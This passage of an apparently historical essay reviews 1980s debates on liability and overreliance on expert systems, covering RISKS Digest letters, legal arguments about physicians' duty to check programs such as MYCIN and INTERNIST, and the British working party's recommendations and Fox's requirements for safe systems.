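No hospital had the program Brown described, so he was predicting the deaths. His reasoning is sound for the doctor, who would often fail the second question of the four-part test for lack of time. It is weaker for the hospital, whose managers would have months before the purchase to try the program on old cases and would know that the night staff could not check its advice.

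William Swan reported a problem he had while making two-sided copies on a new photocopier whose whole manual was on its screen. The instructions got him through one or two paper jams, but the next step was to remove paper from the "duplexor". He did not know what that was, and pressing the help button only repeated the instruction. When he opened the machine to look, the screen displayed an instruction to close the front door. A secretary finally showed him the part. Swan argued that he had not made the mistake of believing the computer, but had trusted an incomplete set of procedures, as people do with printed manuals. A reader can search a printed manual and discover that it never explains a word, whereas the copier's on-screen manual hid the omission. He thought he would have had good grounds to sue if the consequences had been serious.

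His point about hidden gaps was good, but the photocopier was a mild example. He could tell at once from the repeated help message that the instructions had failed, and he lost only time. MYCIN's advice on cholera was much more dangerous because it looked complete.

Another reader, Bjorn Freeman-Benson, rejected a comparison between expert systems and books because people have to consult a book, whereas a program may offer advice unasked or act by itself, as it would if it steered a car. The difference also matters for overreliance, since a driver may have no chance to reject the program's steering.

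Cole doubted that a loss proved the advice wrong. He described an investor, Joe, who planned to keep his money invested for 15 years but sold at the bottom of the crash. The advice might have suited the plan, in which case Joe caused the loss by abandoning it. Cole also asked whether the specialists who supplied the knowledge or the engineers who turned it into rules were responsible for realising that a program needed rules about the mood of the market. The specialists might not have known that the computer would do more than arithmetic.

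Because the law was so unclear, Cole expected an injured person's lawyer to sue everybody involved. George Bray reported that families had already done this over the Therac-25, suing even the engineer who added the editing feature. The parties settled, so no court ruled on whether the operators or the hospitals had been right to trust the machine.

### A doctor's duty to check

Legal writers gave most of their attention to medicine. In *Computer-Aided Medicine*, Mortimer (1989) argued that a patient harmed by a physician's use of an expert system should have to prove negligence, meaning that the physician fell below the profession's ordinary standard. Mortimer drew on a 1981 article by Vincent Brannigan and Ruth Dayhoff, who thought that a physician could reasonably rely on a program to function properly, but should use it critically and exercise independent judgement.

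Brannigan and Dayhoff compared medical programs with navigation charts. A professional has to be able to trust the data on a chart but must still interpret them. If a program flags certain test results, the physician may rely on the flag, but the physician has to supply knowledge of any unusual susceptibility in the patient that would not set off an alert.

Under this standard, physicians would often have an excuse for acting on a false alert, but often not for taking the absence of an alert as approval. The standard was therefore strictest on errors of omission, which training failed to reduce in later experiments. It also assumed that physicians knew which susceptibilities the program covered, but few developers told them.

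The duty to check did not cover everything a computer produced. Mortimer noted that medical staff routinely relied on CT scans without questioning their accuracy, and that nobody expected them to question it. In a New Jersey case of the 1960s, a hypodermic needle broke in a dental patient's jaw, and the court would not hold the dentist strictly liable, meaning liable without having been careless. The dentist had been no better able than the patient to discover the defect. A hidden programming error is similar, because a physician can notice an odd recommendation but cannot inspect the code.

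Mortimer favoured holding manufacturers of mass-produced programs strictly liable for mistakes in carrying out the design, such as a mistyped rule. A mistake in the design itself would still require proof of negligence. MYCIN's cholera advice would have been a design problem, since the program applied its rules correctly. A patient would have had to show that a better design was reasonably available, with expert witnesses to explain it.

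Mortimer thought it conceivable that physicians could also be sued for ignoring a computer, because expert systems might become more reliable than human judgement. A federal appeals court had set a precedent in shipping in 1932, when it held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tugs carried radios.

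The test results that Mortimer cited did not yet support such a duty in medicine. On 43 diagnostic problems from published cases, INTERNIST, a program with information on about 500 diseases, got 25 right, compared with 28 for the treating physicians and 35 for a panel of experts. A physician who always deferred to it would have done slightly worse than the treating physicians. It could still have been useful as a checklist, since it might suggest a disease the physician had forgotten.

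Some developers tried to settle who was responsible through on-screen messages. COMET, a British program of more than 100 rules, advised doctors and medical students on consent to treatment. It opened with a notice that the user was responsible for any decision, and closed by suggesting that users who disagreed with its reasoning discuss the case with teachers or colleagues. Only the closing suggestion gave users a practical way to check the program's advice.

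### Lawsuits that had not happened

Mortimer wrote in 1989 that "at present no case or standard exists" for treating a computer program as a negligent professional. Other works discussed liability as a future possibility. *Expert Systems: A Question of Liability?* (Mykytyn, Mykytyn and Slinkman, 1990) described builders, specialists and users as "potentially" open to legal scrutiny. Hyman's *Liability and risk management for defective expert systems* discussed the "prospect" of lawsuits over medical programs, and *Legal liability and system safety applied to expert systems* (1989) predicted disputes over losses from following a program's wrong advice. None of these works identifies a judgment in which such advice decided the outcome.

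Like the shortage of medical case reports, this lack of judgments is only weak evidence that the advice was safe, partly because disputes that are settled leave no judgment to cite. But a large legal literature is no evidence of harm either, because lawyers have good reason to work out the rules before the first case arrives.

### The British working party

In Britain, the Council for Science and Society, a charity that studied the social effects of technology, set up a working party on expert systems under Margaret Boden, a professor of philosophy and psychology at the University of Sussex. Oxford University Press published the working party's report, *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems*, in 1989. It presented the subject from several points of view, including those of a "believer" and a "social critic". According to Hawkins, in *Book reviews*, the critic warned against accepting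 a system's advice uncritically and against misplaced belief in its wisdom.

The working party worried most about military systems that acted without a person's decision. Tebbutt (about 1988), in *Will we let expert systems into our lives?*, quoted its warning that nobody would know whether a battlefield system worked "until it is too late". The working party based this forecast on an existing limitation, which was that nobody could test such a system realistically.

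The computer scientist Brian Randell summarised the thirteen recommendations for RISKS Digest's *RISKS-FORUM Digest* (1990). They fall roughly into these groups:

| Subject | What the working party recommended |
|---|---|
| Education | Teach schoolchildren about expert systems, and offer more university courses that combine them with the study of the mind |
| Use | Complement human workers instead of replacing them, keep computers out of work that needs empathy, such as psychiatric help, and start a government programme in health care |
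| Danger | Pay great attention to military command systems and to programs that make decisions by themselves |
| Rights | Entitle people to know the rules by which a computer processes their data |
| Vendors | Adopt a code of practice, carry compulsory insurance against users' claims, and follow industry standards, especially for the interface with the user |
| Profession and state | Have professional associations adopt codes of conduct, consider regulation by statute later, and do not set up a closed professional body |

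The working party clearly did not want people to avoid expert systems, since it thought a health programme would be popular and eventually save money. Several of its thirteen proposals could reduce overreliance, particularly education and better interfaces. Compulsory insurance would help users only if they could first win a claim, which the IBM case had shown was difficult in Illinois. Randell's summary of the proposals includes no tests of how users respond when a program is wrong, which could have replaced some of the forecasts with measurements.

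Hawkins, who worked in industry, thought the report valuable but too narrow. It covered public fields such as health, education and law, but not the far more numerous systems that each affected a small group of people inside a company. It also left out the risk that British firms would lose business, and workers their jobs, if competitors adopted the technology first. This was a fair argument about disuse, though Hawkins did not estimate the losses.

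In *Book reviews*, Nicholls, of Oxford University, thought expert systems more dangerous than ordinary programs because their designers made them seem natural and human, which made their mistakes more plausible. Nicholls also doubted that explanations would protect users, since few could evaluate a chain of reasoning and seeing one would only strengthen their impression that the system was correct. That is a reasonable fear about explanations like MYCIN's, but Nicholls cited no experiment. Paul Lehner found that users did better when they understood a little of how a system worked, which suggests that the effect of an explanation depends on whether the user can follow it.

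Nicholls also objected that the report described programs as able to "reason" and "contemplate". The working party had immediately added that this list of abilities was more wishful than accurate, but Nicholls thought the caveat did not undo the harm. Nicholls found some of the recommendations too tentative, vague or impractical, and thought even the good ones might be neglected in the rush to install new systems.

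### What a safe expert system would need

John Fox, a British researcher on medical decision aids, cited the working party the following year in an editorial, *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990). He wrote that concern was growing about the "potential" for catastrophic errors and about catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish, but he described no catastrophe that had already happened. The concern had reached British television.

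He argued that copying specialists' rules was not enough to make a system safe. Research had shown that even experts misjudge probabilities, forget things and lose track when they have too much information, so designers should not accept their knowledge without question. But good experts know when to make an exception to a rule, and which decisions to leave to others.

Fox therefore wanted a system to identify the kind of decision required, assess how reliable its information was, and change its goal if the situation changed. He added two requirements about responsibility: a skilled supervisor should be able to override the system where practical, and people should be able to find out the reasons for an error. For this, users and auditors would need access to the options the system had considered, its data, its assumptions and the known limits of its methods.

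The power to override would be of little use to a supervisor who had lost the skill to recognise a bad answer, as Lisanne Bainbridge had warned in 1983. The second requirement would have helped explain the one-line entry about the Nevada overdose. An investigator could have learned the program's conclusion and the rules that produced it, but would still have had to ask the physician why they accepted the conclusion.
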